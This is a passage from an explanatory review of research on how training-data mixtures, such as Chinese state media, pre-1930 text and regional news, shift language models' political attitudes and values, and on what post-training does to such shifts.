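The team asked each version 144 questions about China. Of these, 84 were about institutions such as the courts and local elections, 45 about five leaders from Mao Zedong to Xi Jinping, and 15 about the country and its political system. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the trained model's answer with the baseline's and judged which reflected more positively on China. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer more positive, so 50% means no overall difference.

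With Chinese questions, the win rate was almost 80% in the first version of the model the team saved, which was a tenth of the way through training and had been trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news. Because a win rate can't exceed 100%, more than half of any possible rise had already happened by then. The dose-response curve therefore shows little about the effect of smaller doses, and the team would need to save versions during the first 100 steps to find where the rise begins.

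The further training used 6,400 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or no more than 3.3 million tokens in total. Llama 2's pretraining data already included roughly 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, about 800 times as much.

The order of training probably explains much of this, because new text tends to overwrite some of what a model learned earlier, and the scripted articles were the last text the model was trained on before fine-tuning. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's plain-language account of the research in Good Authority, gives the same warning. Mixing the same articles into the original pretraining data would probably have a much smaller effect. Although the experiment is good evidence of the direction in which such text pushes a model, it is a poor guide to the size of the effect a given data reweighting would have.

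A win rate of 80% on 144 questions has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. That margin accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, because the main experiment had only one run per corpus. Many of the questions are also near-duplicates, such as whether China is a dictatorship, an autocracy or an authoritarian country, so the true margin is probably wider.

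### More Chinese text or more state text

All three corpora made the model's answers to Chinese questions more favourable to China. Scripted news had the strongest effect, even compared with non-scripted news on similar topics. Waight and colleagues published the four models' answers to several questions, and the table summarises the answers to two of those questions. The trained models are the final versions, after 64,000 examples.

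| Model | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes, the central government holds the power | To a certain extent |
| Web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, voting is free and there are several parties |
| Non-scripted news | No, the system is a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

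On the first question, the answers were more favourable when the state had more influence over the training text. On the second, the model trained on ordinary web pages answered more favourably than the one trained on non-scripted news.

The additional effect of scripted news could be read as the effect of its source, but some of the effect of web pages may also come from state influence rather than from Chinese text in general. People in China write web pages under censorship, which removes criticism of the government, and official phrases spread well beyond official sites. The team could exclude pages that repeated long passages from state media, but it could not restore what the censors had deleted.

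The result may have other causes. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about their own country. The extra training may also have improved the model's Chinese, and GPT-4o may have rated its answers as more positive because they were fuller and more fluent.

A fourth corpus would help to separate these explanations. It would contain Chinese text from outside the state's control, such as newspapers from Taiwan or Chinese communities abroad. If a model became more critical of Beijing after training on this text, that would suggest the source matters more than the language. If it became more favourable, we would have to suspect the language or the extra training itself.

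The comparison of scripted with non-scripted news is the cleanest in the experiment, because both are Chinese newspaper articles from the same years. It probably understates the effect of state control, since the state controls both kinds of article. It is also indirect, because GPT-4o compared each trained model only with the baseline. The difference between two win rates therefore does not show how often one trained model's answer would beat the other's.

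### Other languages, countries and models

The training also made answers to English questions about China more favourable, but less so than answers to Chinese ones. It had much less effect on answers about the other five countries tested (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Russia and North Korea), which suggests that it did not simply make the model more positive about all governments.

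The team also asked the questions about China in six other languages or scripts, using the model trained on scripted news. The shift was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, smaller in Korean, and weaker in Vietnamese, Russian and Spanish. Waight and colleagues attribute this pattern to shared tokens, since Japanese uses many of the same characters as Chinese. The result in traditional Chinese is unsurprising because it is a different script for the same language. The Japanese result is better evidence for their explanation, but one language can't establish the mechanism.

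The main result held up under several changes to the procedure:

- The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a later model that had learned from far more text. Scripted news again made its answers about China more favourable, with spillover into other languages.
- Training a smaller adapter made little difference.
- When GPT-4o rated each answer on its own as positive or not, scripted news still raised the share of positive answers most.
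- Translating the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese weakened the effect of all three corpora.

The last result suggests that the English fine-tuning weakened the effect of the new Chinese text less than fine-tuning usually would. Commercial developers fine-tune their models in many languages and on far more examples, so the same text might influence their models' answers less.

### State media in ordinary training data

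A developer who gives more weight to Chinese web text also gives more weight to any state media it contains. To measure how much it contains, Waight and colleagues compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with about 620,000 scripted articles and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They matched documents that shared many five-word sequences. At the threshold the researchers chose, two annotators agreed that in at least 86% of the matched pairs they checked, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

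Overall, 1.64% of documents (3.1 million) matched a state text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Most matches shared only some passages with a state text and were not reprints.

Documents containing state media phrasing outnumber those containing Chinese Wikipedia text by about 12 to 1 when the team matches both by wording. The team also reports a ratio of 41 to 1, but that comparison is less fair because the team identified Wikipedia documents by web address, which misses Wikipedia text that other sites have copied.

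Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who gave those sites less weight to reduce the influence of state media would therefore miss most of the matched documents.

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the team looked for traces of state media in the models' output. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word. This rate was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Solomon Messing, a member of the team, repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates. The results are good evidence that the models trained on such text, but a model can memorise a slogan without favouring the slogan's view in its other answers.

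### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If state media affects Chinese answers more than English ones, commercial models should be more favourable to China when asked in Chinese. The team tested this by asking GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing the original language. On average, 75.3% of them chose the answer originally given in Chinese. For 191 questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

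Amayuelas and colleagues found that Chinese shifted models' answers about China's government in a consistent direction, though no language did so across political topics. They found the same effect of Chinese in other models and with real questions from Chinese speakers, 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The 75.3% figure measures an effect of prompting, whereas the similar 80% figure from the training experiment measures an effect of training. The table lists both with the team's other comparisons on China.

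| Answers compared | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 after 6,400 scripted examples, against the baseline, in Chinese | GPT-4o | almost 80% |
| GPT-3.5 in Chinese, against English | Nine people | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 in Chinese, against English | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o in Chinese, against English | GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet in Chinese, against English | Claude 3 Opus | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus in Chinese, against English | Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
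| DeepSeek-R1, against GPT-4o in the same language | GPT-4o | 99% |

The models, the judges and, for the human test, the questions all differ. Even if they were the same, a win rate would not measure how far apart two answers are. If we could score each answer from 0 to 10 for favourability, a trained model that beat its baseline on 115 of 144 questions and lost on the other 29 would have a win rate of 80%, whatever the margins were. Its average gain would be 0.12 points if every win and loss was by 0.2 points, and 2.4 points if every win and loss was by 4 points.

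The 75.3% is also ambiguous because it is an average over nine people. It could mean that all nine preferred the Chinese answer on three quarters of the questions, or that about seven of the nine preferred it on every question. A majority preferred it on most questions about China. The result for other countries was near even partly because clear preferences in opposite directions on different questions averaged out.

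One way to make win rates more comparable is to link them. *Cross-Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, describes a comparison of nine current models in Chinese and English, which gives 18 combinations of model and language. The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each combination a score s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

A chain of comparisons connects every combination to every other, so all 18 scores lie on one scale. Messing reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China in both languages. However, the scores depend on how reliably a judge prefers one answer to another, so even a tiny difference would produce a huge gap in scores if the judge always noticed it.

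The DeepSeek results also show why the audits of commercial models can't isolate the effect of training data. DeepSeek has a different data mixture, but its developers also work under Chinese regulation and choose their own post-training. The gap between one model's Chinese and English answers has other possible causes too. Developers may post-train a model differently in each language, and a word such as "autocracy" may carry a different tone in Chinese.

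### The pattern across countries

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same gap in 37 other countries. They chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a national language, so that one government's media policy would affect most of the text in that language. They asked four GPT and Claude models roughly 134 questions per country about its institutions, leaders and political system, in both the country's own language and English.

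For countries that the campaign group Reporters Without Borders rates lower on press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. For the freest countries, there was little difference, or the local answers were slightly more critical. The pattern also appeared with other measures of media freedom. It largely disappeared when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages do not just make a model more polite about governments in general.

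The models in the published paper are now old. In the rerun on current models, across 38 countries, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable the local-language answers were. Every current model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The rerun also used more robust judging. According to *Model Audit*, another page on the website, a panel of six models from different developers judged the Chinese and English answers, whereas in the original audit GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models.

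A correlation of −0.89 is very strong, but it doesn't show that state media caused the pattern. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth, political history and the amount of text in their languages. Their citizens may write approvingly of the government out of conviction or caution, without repeating state media. Some pairings of country and language are also odd. The team matched South Africa with Afrikaans, the first language of only a minority there.

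Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of them together. That conclusion is reasonable for China, because the training experiment shows that the text can cause the shift, and the memorised phrases show that commercial models were very probably trained on it. For the other 37 countries, the only evidence is the correlation.

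### American news and opinion polls

The win rates show that answers moved towards the Chinese government's position, but not whether they moved towards public opinion in China. In an earlier study, *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues did compare models trained on news with the people who follow it. They trained separate copies of BERT, an early Google model that fills gaps in text, each on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or the public broadcaster NPR. The weekly collections averaged only about 384 articles.

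They turned questions from Pew Research Center surveys in spring 2020 into sentences with a gap, such as "The coronavirus outbreak is a ___ threat to the health of the U.S. population". The score for an answer such as "minor" was

score = probability in the news-trained model / probability in the original BERT

with the probabilities of synonyms added to the numerator. If the original BERT gave "minor" a probability of 0.10 and the copy trained on Fox News gave it and its synonyms 0.15, the score would be 1.5. The team then correlated the scores with the share of each outlet's audience that had chosen the answer. With 32 questions, two answers each and four audiences, they had 256 pairs of numbers.

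The correlation was 0.458, compared with 0.274 for BERT without the news training. It was similar when the team reworded the sentences automatically (0.500 and 0.406 for two methods). It was far lower without the synonyms (0.190) or with a much simpler model based on three-word sequences (0.237).

These results show that a week of news can help predict poll answers, but they are weaker evidence that each copy picked up the opinions of its own outlet's audience. Any news from March 2020 would have taught BERT that the virus was a serious threat, and most Americans in all four audiences came to agree. A stricter test would check whether the Fox News copy predicted Fox viewers' answers better than the CNN copy did. The comparison with the original BERT is also uneven, because the original's score was a plain probability rather than a ratio.

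Chu and colleagues found that the predictions were better for audiences that followed the news closely. They also concluded that media diet has predictive power beyond age, education, race and sex. In the regression that includes those characteristics, however, the media score alone is not significant (−0.204, with a confidence interval that includes zero), and only its combination with attention to the news is (0.523). They noted that their study does not measure causes. People choose news that suits their opinions, so a model can predict an audience's answers even if the coverage did not change anyone's opinions.

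In a second test, the team trained models on economic news and compared them with 24 months of consumer confidence surveys. The overall correlation was only 0.104, but it varied greatly with the type of question:

| Subject of the question | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The country's economy, compared with the past | 0.376 |
| The country's economy in the future | 0.264 |
| The respondent's own situation in the future | 0.129 |
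| The respondent's own situation, compared with the past | −0.265 |

The low overall figure may partly reflect poor data on who followed which news. The consumer surveys had no questions about media habits, so the team inferred them from respondents' age, sex, region and education. Poor data would not explain the differences between types of question, which make sense if people rely on the news to learn about the national economy but can check their own finances directly.

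### Attitudes to a government and broader values

The same distinction limits what we can learn about values from either study. Newspapers constantly write about leaders, institutions and the state of the country, and state newspapers do so in set phrases that clearly approve or disapprove. They write much less about whether divorce is justifiable or how important God is in a person's life. A model can learn a newspaper's opinion of the government directly from the text, but it would have to infer most of the values on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

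Attitudes to current affairs also change much faster than the values that the World Values Survey measures. The models of Chu and colleagues predicted that the share of *New York Times* readers who considered the coronavirus a minor threat would fall from about 45% in late January 2020 to about 25% within a few months, and the surveys showed a similar decline. Values usually take years or decades to change that much.

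Some of the questions about China, such as whether it is an autocracy, are mainly about how to classify its political system. People can agree on the answer and still disagree about whether autocracy is good. Respondents to the World Values Survey instead rate how good it would be to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections. Training on scripted news might not make a model rate such a leader more favourably, since the text praises China as a democracy. The survey also covers confidence in the government, and Chinese respondents report unusually high trust. Training on state media could bring a model's answers on that topic closer to the Chinese public's, even though the government wrote the text.

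## Models trained on historical text or from scratch on a chosen corpus

Waight and colleagues knew which articles they had added to Llama 2, but they added them after the model had already trained on two trillion tokens of other text. A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so everything it learns in pretraining comes from the corpus its developers chose. The developers can also spread the text they are studying through the whole run. Training from scratch takes far more computation than continued pretraining, so most of these models are small.

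Historical language models, which learn only from text written before a certain year, are the most extreme examples of reweighting. The usual sampling rule changes how evenly the data is split among languages but never reduces a language's share to zero. A corpus that stops at 1930 gives every later year a share of zero, so training on it can show how far a model's values move when reweighting removes some data entirely.

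### Why imitation is not enough

Prompting a modern model to write as if it lived in the past would be cheaper than training one on historical text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested this approach by having GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They trained another model to date text and used it to estimate when each continuation was written. They then compared these estimates with those for real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance used for alignment scores. The divergence was 0.310 when GPT-4o was given one example of period prose and 0.350 when it was given twenty. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model they trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

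Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 period passages lowered the divergence to 0.002, but experts still identified the real passage 56% of the time when they saw it beside three generated ones. One of the three came from a model fine-tuned on period text, and experts chose it 30% of the time. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives may require pretraining on period text. They did not include GPT-1914 in the expert test, so its main proven advantage is that it can't have learned anything from later books.

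Several larger models have followed. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists historical models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters and cutoff years from 1875 to 1930.

### Talkie and GPT-5.5 on twelve moral topics

The largest of these, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared its moral judgments with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the experiment, 240 British and American participants guessed how one of the two models would judge various situations. The main aim was to measure whether this changed their view of how moral people were a century ago. To score the guesses, the team first determined each model's position on 12 topics. The two models' positions were opposite on ten.

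The team turned old poll questions into unfinished sentences. For example, a 1936 question about married women earning money became a sentence about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both. Talkie completed each sentence with one word and then a reason. Its word for spanking a misbehaving child was "justifiable". Its word for marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful", and the reason was that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". That completion is partly a prediction about how such marriages turn out, so even a one-word answer can be hard to read as a moral position.

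The 12 topics were never meant to represent morality in general. The team started with about 420 question wordings, mostly from Gallup polls first conducted between the mid-1930s and 1969, and 44 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972. They had found those 44 by looking for the questions on which American opinion had changed most. They then kept questions that asked for a moral evaluation, made sense to readers in both 1930 and the present, and did not depend on later events. Of the 41 that remained, they chose eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey:

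- women's paid work after marriage, and women in high political office
- contraception and abortion
- premarital sex, same-sex relations and the employment of a gay teacher
- interracial marriage
- the death penalty, euthanasia, the spanking of children and police permits for guns

We would expect people in 1930 and people today to disagree on many of these topics. A list that included theft, lying and cruelty to animals would probably have produced much more agreement. The result of ten out of twelve therefore shows that removing modern text can reverse a model's position on contested topics, but it is not an estimate of how often this happens across moral questions.

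The team checked Talkie's historical accuracy by comparing its answers with the majority view in the eight Gallup polls. Talkie sided with the majority on five. If we leave out abortion, because the 1962 poll asked about specific cases and the sentence did not, it matched on five of seven. Guessing would match at least five of eight 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that Talkie holds the opinions of the public of its day. The mismatches are also hard to interpret. No national polls on these topics exist from before 1930, and the question on premarital sex dates from 1969, when opinion may already have changed. The people who wrote books and newspapers in the 1920s were also not a cross-section of the population.

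Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in much more than their training data. GPT-5.5 has had extensive post-training, whereas the team describes the version of Talkie that supplied the judgments as having no instruction tuning. Each model judged every topic 25 times, and in 94 of its 300 initial answers GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side. The team then limited GPT-5.5 to two options, a restriction Talkie did not need. Some of the ten disagreements may therefore involve topics on which GPT-5.5 would normally stay neutral. Talkie's answers were divided on euthanasia and spanking.

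### A closer comparison

Yakura and colleagues point out that Talkie could be better compared with talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same architecture but was trained on 260 billion tokens of modern web text. Giving both base models the 12 sentences would remove the differences in size and post-training, and would require no new training.

*Introducing talkie*, by the model's developers Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, reports that the 1930 model does worse on standard tests than its twin trained on web pages, although both used the same amount of computation. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap in knowledge. The two perform similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, so a values survey in simple language might be fair to both. The developers suspect that errors in scanned text and the corpus's subject matter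 explain the rest of the gap. The subject matter would also complicate a values comparison, since a difference between the models could come from training on patents and court judgments instead of web pages, rather than from the age of the text.

A series of models with different cutoffs would show whether values shift gradually. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, describes such a series, Ranke-4B, from researchers at the University of Zurich. Its four-billion-parameter models have cutoffs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A steady shift in survey answers in one direction across the five cutoffs would be less likely to be due to chance than a difference between two models.

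Any such test depends on the corpus ending when its developers think it does. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to build a corpus of Chinese text from before 1840 by dating each book from the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting corpus had almost no text from after 1644 except scattered modern material, some from the twentieth century.

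Liu then redated the books and trained a new model. Liu tested it by measuring its error in predicting a later history of the Qing dynasty, relative to a modern model's error. This relative error was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The ratio was about 1.00 when one modern model was compared with another. The new corpus still contained at least four books that were probably written after 1840, and the test did not detect them. A developer who labels web pages by country faces the same difficulty, because mislabeled pages make the shares in a data mixture inaccurate.

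### Nine centuries of text added to Llama 3

An earlier approach was to train a modern model further on historical text. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 separately on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same instructions, which GPT-4 had selected from three modern datasets because they belonged to no particular period and expressed no moral preference. Differences between the centuries' models therefore can't come from different post-training data.

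To measure the models' values, the team took 1,868 questions from a set of moral dilemmas, a questionnaire on moral foundations and a questionnaire on worldviews. They added rewordings and new scenarios, bringing the total to 5,104. For most questions, they averaged the probability of a positive answer over several ways of asking. For worldview questions with four options, they asked the model for its favourite and least favourite. They grouped the results into 19 dimensions.

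The clearest trends were in the texts. Qiu and colleagues analysed these with a separate language model and found that the prominence of religion peaked in the 16th century, during the Reformation, and fell sharply after the 17th. But they acknowledge that the historical models had only a limited ability to reflect such trends. This is a serious weakness, because ProgressGym's benchmarks use the models to represent the people of each century.

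The small amount of text is one possible reason. The whole collection was 38 gigabytes, or roughly 9.5 billion tokens at four characters per token, which is about 0.06% of the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's original training. Each model received only its own century's part. However, how closely the added text relates to the questions may matter more than its volume. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama 2's answers about China with no more than 3.3 million tokens of state news, but those articles dealt directly with the government that the questions were about. Most pages of an old book have little to do with any given moral dilemma.

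*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) reports clearer trends over a shorter period. After fine-tuning on books from the 1950s, Llama 3 depicted chief executives as men in 60% of its responses and as women in 8%. After fine-tuning on books from the 2010s, the figures were 42% and 22%. The association of Islam with defacing a monument rose from 22% to 48% over the same decades. These results concern stereotypes, which a model can pick up from the way authors describe characters, and do not show whether the model would say that women should run companies.

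### News from one continent at a time

Models trained from scratch on regional text are rarer. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained 33 models with 500 million or one billion parameters, and two with three billion, on English-language news labelled by country. Some were trained on news from one continent, some on news from three, and some on news from all four in the collection. The one-continent and four-continent models each received 41.9 billion tokens and had the same training procedure as others of their size. Because all the news was in English, the design separates region from language, which comparisons of Arabic and English training can't do.

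The models trained on one continent's news predicted articles from that continent better than those from elsewhere, so the regional mixture clearly affected them. But the runs also differed in how often they repeated text, because the collection had about four million African articles and ten million American ones. If the articles were of similar length, the African model's training repeated its text about two and a half times as often as the American model's.

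The team mainly wanted to know whether a model can choose the right fact for a place. They trained half of the single-continent and four-continent models on articles preceded by their web address, country and continent, and the other half on the same articles without these labels. They asked 1,700 pairs of questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", changing only the country given in the prompt. A model passed if its preference moved towards the correct answer for both countries.

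| Four-continent model | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The labels improved results by two or three percentage points, and the larger model improved them by about 16. A values experiment with very small models could therefore miss an effect that would appear in larger ones.

These are facts, not values, but the single-continent models would still suit a values survey because they differ mainly in where their news came from.

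### English with one other language

The closest existing experiment on language, by the same researchers, is *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), which trained 40 models with 310 million parameters from scratch. Some learned only English, and the others learned English together with Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. The study examined where the models placed 1,000 English concepts on 50 contrasts, for example, whether they placed "wedding dress" closer to red or white.

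Two separately trained models store words in different coordinates, so the team first used 3,000 common English words to rotate one model's coordinates onto the other's. Then they calculated

excess = disagreement(English-only, bilingual) − average disagreement(English-only, English-only with another seed)

An excess of zero means that adding a language moved the concepts no more than starting again with a different random seed. The table gives the median excess across the eight languages. One training step is about 33,000 tokens.

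| What the two models had in common | English-only model | Bilingual model | Excess, same English documents | Excess, different English documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The median excess was positive in all four comparisons, though the results for some individual languages were quite uncertain. This is good evidence that a second language can change how a model represents English concepts, but it is less clear that the language itself is responsible. In the first row, the bilingual model trained for twice as long, and in the second, it trained on half as much English. As with any data mixture, the team could not add a language while holding both the length of training and the amount of English constant.

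They could do so by comparing the bilingual models with one another. The Chinese and French models, for instance, had the same amount of English and the same total training. The team gives 12 examples of concepts that moved in opposite directions depending on the second language, but it chose them to illustrate such reversals, so we can't infer from them how common reversals are.

The team drew on research into cross-cultural values to choose the contrasts, which include "individual" and "collective". But the experiment measures the models' internal representations, and a concept's position on such a contrast does not show how a model would answer a survey. The team also did not test whether Chinese text moved concepts towards the associations of Chinese speakers. The models were tiny, and each bilingual one was trained on only about 100 million tokens.

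### The missing experiment

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) noted that little research had explored whether multilingual models capture different moral norms. Four years later, researchers appear not to have published an experiment that trains models from scratch on different language or regional shares and then gives them a values survey. Foroutan and colleagues varied the share of English but tested prediction and competence, not values.

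Work on AI safety suggests that such an experiment could find an effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on corpora that differed only in their content about AI systems. Adding more synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations improved the models' alignment, meaning safe behaviour rather than agreement with a population. However, those examples showed the kind of behaviour the researchers tested. Ordinary Arabic text relates much less directly to a survey's questions, so its effect may be smaller.

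A minimal experiment could use two sets of models, one trained on English and Arabic and the other, as a control, on English and Korean. In both sets, the second language would make up 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the same total number of tokens. Several shares are necessary because the effect may level off early or appear only above a certain amount. At each share, the Arabic and Korean models would be trained on the same amount of English and for equally long, so comparing them would avoid the difficulty in *Double Trouble*.

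The researchers would then post-train every model on the same examples in the same languages. They would ask each model the survey questions in English, Arabic and Korean, using many wordings and one fixed system prompt, and compare its answers with those of Egyptians, South Koreans and Americans. Reading tests in all three languages would show whether a model had understood the questions. The English questions would be the most informative because both sets of models would have had equal practice in English. If Arabic text conveys values, the Arabic models should answer more like Egyptians than the Korean models do, and the Korean models should answer more like South Koreans. Asking in all three languages would also measure the prompting effect in the same models, on the same scale as the training effect.

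Each combination needs several runs with different seeds, because two models with identical data can still give different answers. Suppose that alignment scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, and that the researchers train k models on each mixture. A difference between two mixtures is then statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds

t × σ × √(2/k)

where t depends on the number of runs. With a σ of 1.5 points, which is only a guess, the difference would have to exceed 3.4 points with three seeds (t = 2.78) and 2.2 points with five (t = 2.31). Either would be enough to detect an effect as large as AceGPT's 4.8-point gain on Egyptian answers.

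Testing four shares in two languages with five seeds each would take 40 runs, the same number as in *Double Trouble*. The models would have to be much larger to answer a survey sensibly, probably at least three billion parameters, judging by the results of *MAPLE*. If the Arabic models moved towards Egyptian opinion, training another set on Arabic translations of English text would show whether the cause was the language or what Arabic speakers write in it.

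## What later training stages do to the shift

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, but many of the best-controlled experiments on training text stop at the base model or add only light fine-tuning. If a new data mixture shifts a model's values in pretraining, one of three things could happen to the shift before the model reaches its users:

- Post-training erases the shift, and no test can find it any more.
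- Post-training hides it. The default answers no longer show it, but a suitable prompt or the model's internal states still do.
- The shift persists in the default answers.

To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would need to survey two base models that differ only in their data mixture, both before and after identical post-training. The closest published result is that the shift caused by Chinese state media data remained after English post-training, but that post-training used fewer than 7,000 examples. Most other evidence comes from studies that follow a single pretrained model through the later stages.

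### Surveying a base model

Measuring the shift before post-training is difficult because base models have not learned to answer questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on multiple-choice opinion questions. All three picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so the team did not score these models. Averaging over different option orders would only have made them look evenly divided.

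Other formats work better. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model survey questions as plain text to continue, and got usable answers in 9,988 of 10,000 cases. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) added "Response:" after each question, let the base models write freely, and had GPT-4o classify the answers.

Because of these workarounds, a base model and its chat version often receive different prompts, so some of the change between stages may come from the prompt format. Comparing two base models in the same format avoids this problem.

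### Which stage moves the answers most

Bhatia and colleagues followed two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models, with three to eight billion parameters, through post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They defined drift as the change in a stance's average probability from the start to the end of a training stage.

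Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. When the three-billion-parameter Llama was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearing its peak within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts were similar to the leanings of the data, although neither dataset's creators meant to teach opinions. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

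Preference training came next. In this stage, the model learns from pairs of responses, one of which people or another model preferred. The team tried three algorithms on a common dataset, UltraFeedback:

| Algorithm | Neutral on immigration | Neutral on climate change | Supportive on climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.10 | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| DPO | −0.12 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | −0.17 | −0.24 | +0.27 |

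Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems too strong for a drift of 0.27. Still, they are smaller than the largest changes from fine-tuning. The team found that the preferred and rejected responses in such datasets usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style, which probably explains the smaller changes.

To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive responses were preferred, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 towards support on immigration, SimPO 0.15 and PPO none. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, which probably explains why it produced no drift.

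Training on WildChat might make two models with different pretraining mixtures both neutral on immigration, which would remove much of the difference between them. The study did not test this because it did not examine the influence of pretraining. Its confidence intervals also do not account for variation between training runs.

### Varying the mixture of opinions after pretraining

Liu and colleagues did measure that variation, in an experiment that applies data reweighting to post-training. They took Pew survey questions on which two groups of Americans most often gave different answers, including 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans. They then built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples. The agreement score is

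agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's most common answer. A score of 0.5 means no lean.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on reworded versions of the questions it was trained on. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers and rewards the better ones. The stages before the last used equal numbers of Democratic and Republican answers.

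| Training stages | Democratic share in the last stage | Agreement with Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 60% | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 60% | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | 60% | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | 60% | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 80% | 0.74 |

A modest majority in the data usually became a larger one in the answers. The last row is an exception, although that sequence of stages also exaggerated the majority slightly on average. On questions outside the training data, the lean was smaller and levelled off when one group supplied less than 30% or more than 70% of the examples. Pretraining text may not have the same effect, because these examples directly answered opinion questions.

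Across three random seeds, the agreement score's standard deviation was typically between 1.2 and 7.6 points out of 100, depending on the model and training stages. For Llama with fine-tuning alone, it was 4.2 points. At that level of variation, with three runs per mixture, a difference between two mixtures would have to exceed about 9.5 points to be statistically significant. AceGPT's gain on Egyptian answers was 4.8 points. The two scores are not directly comparable, and agreement is probably noisier because it covers only questions that divide the groups. Even so, comparing mixtures using a single training run of each could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

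### Whether later training removes an earlier lean

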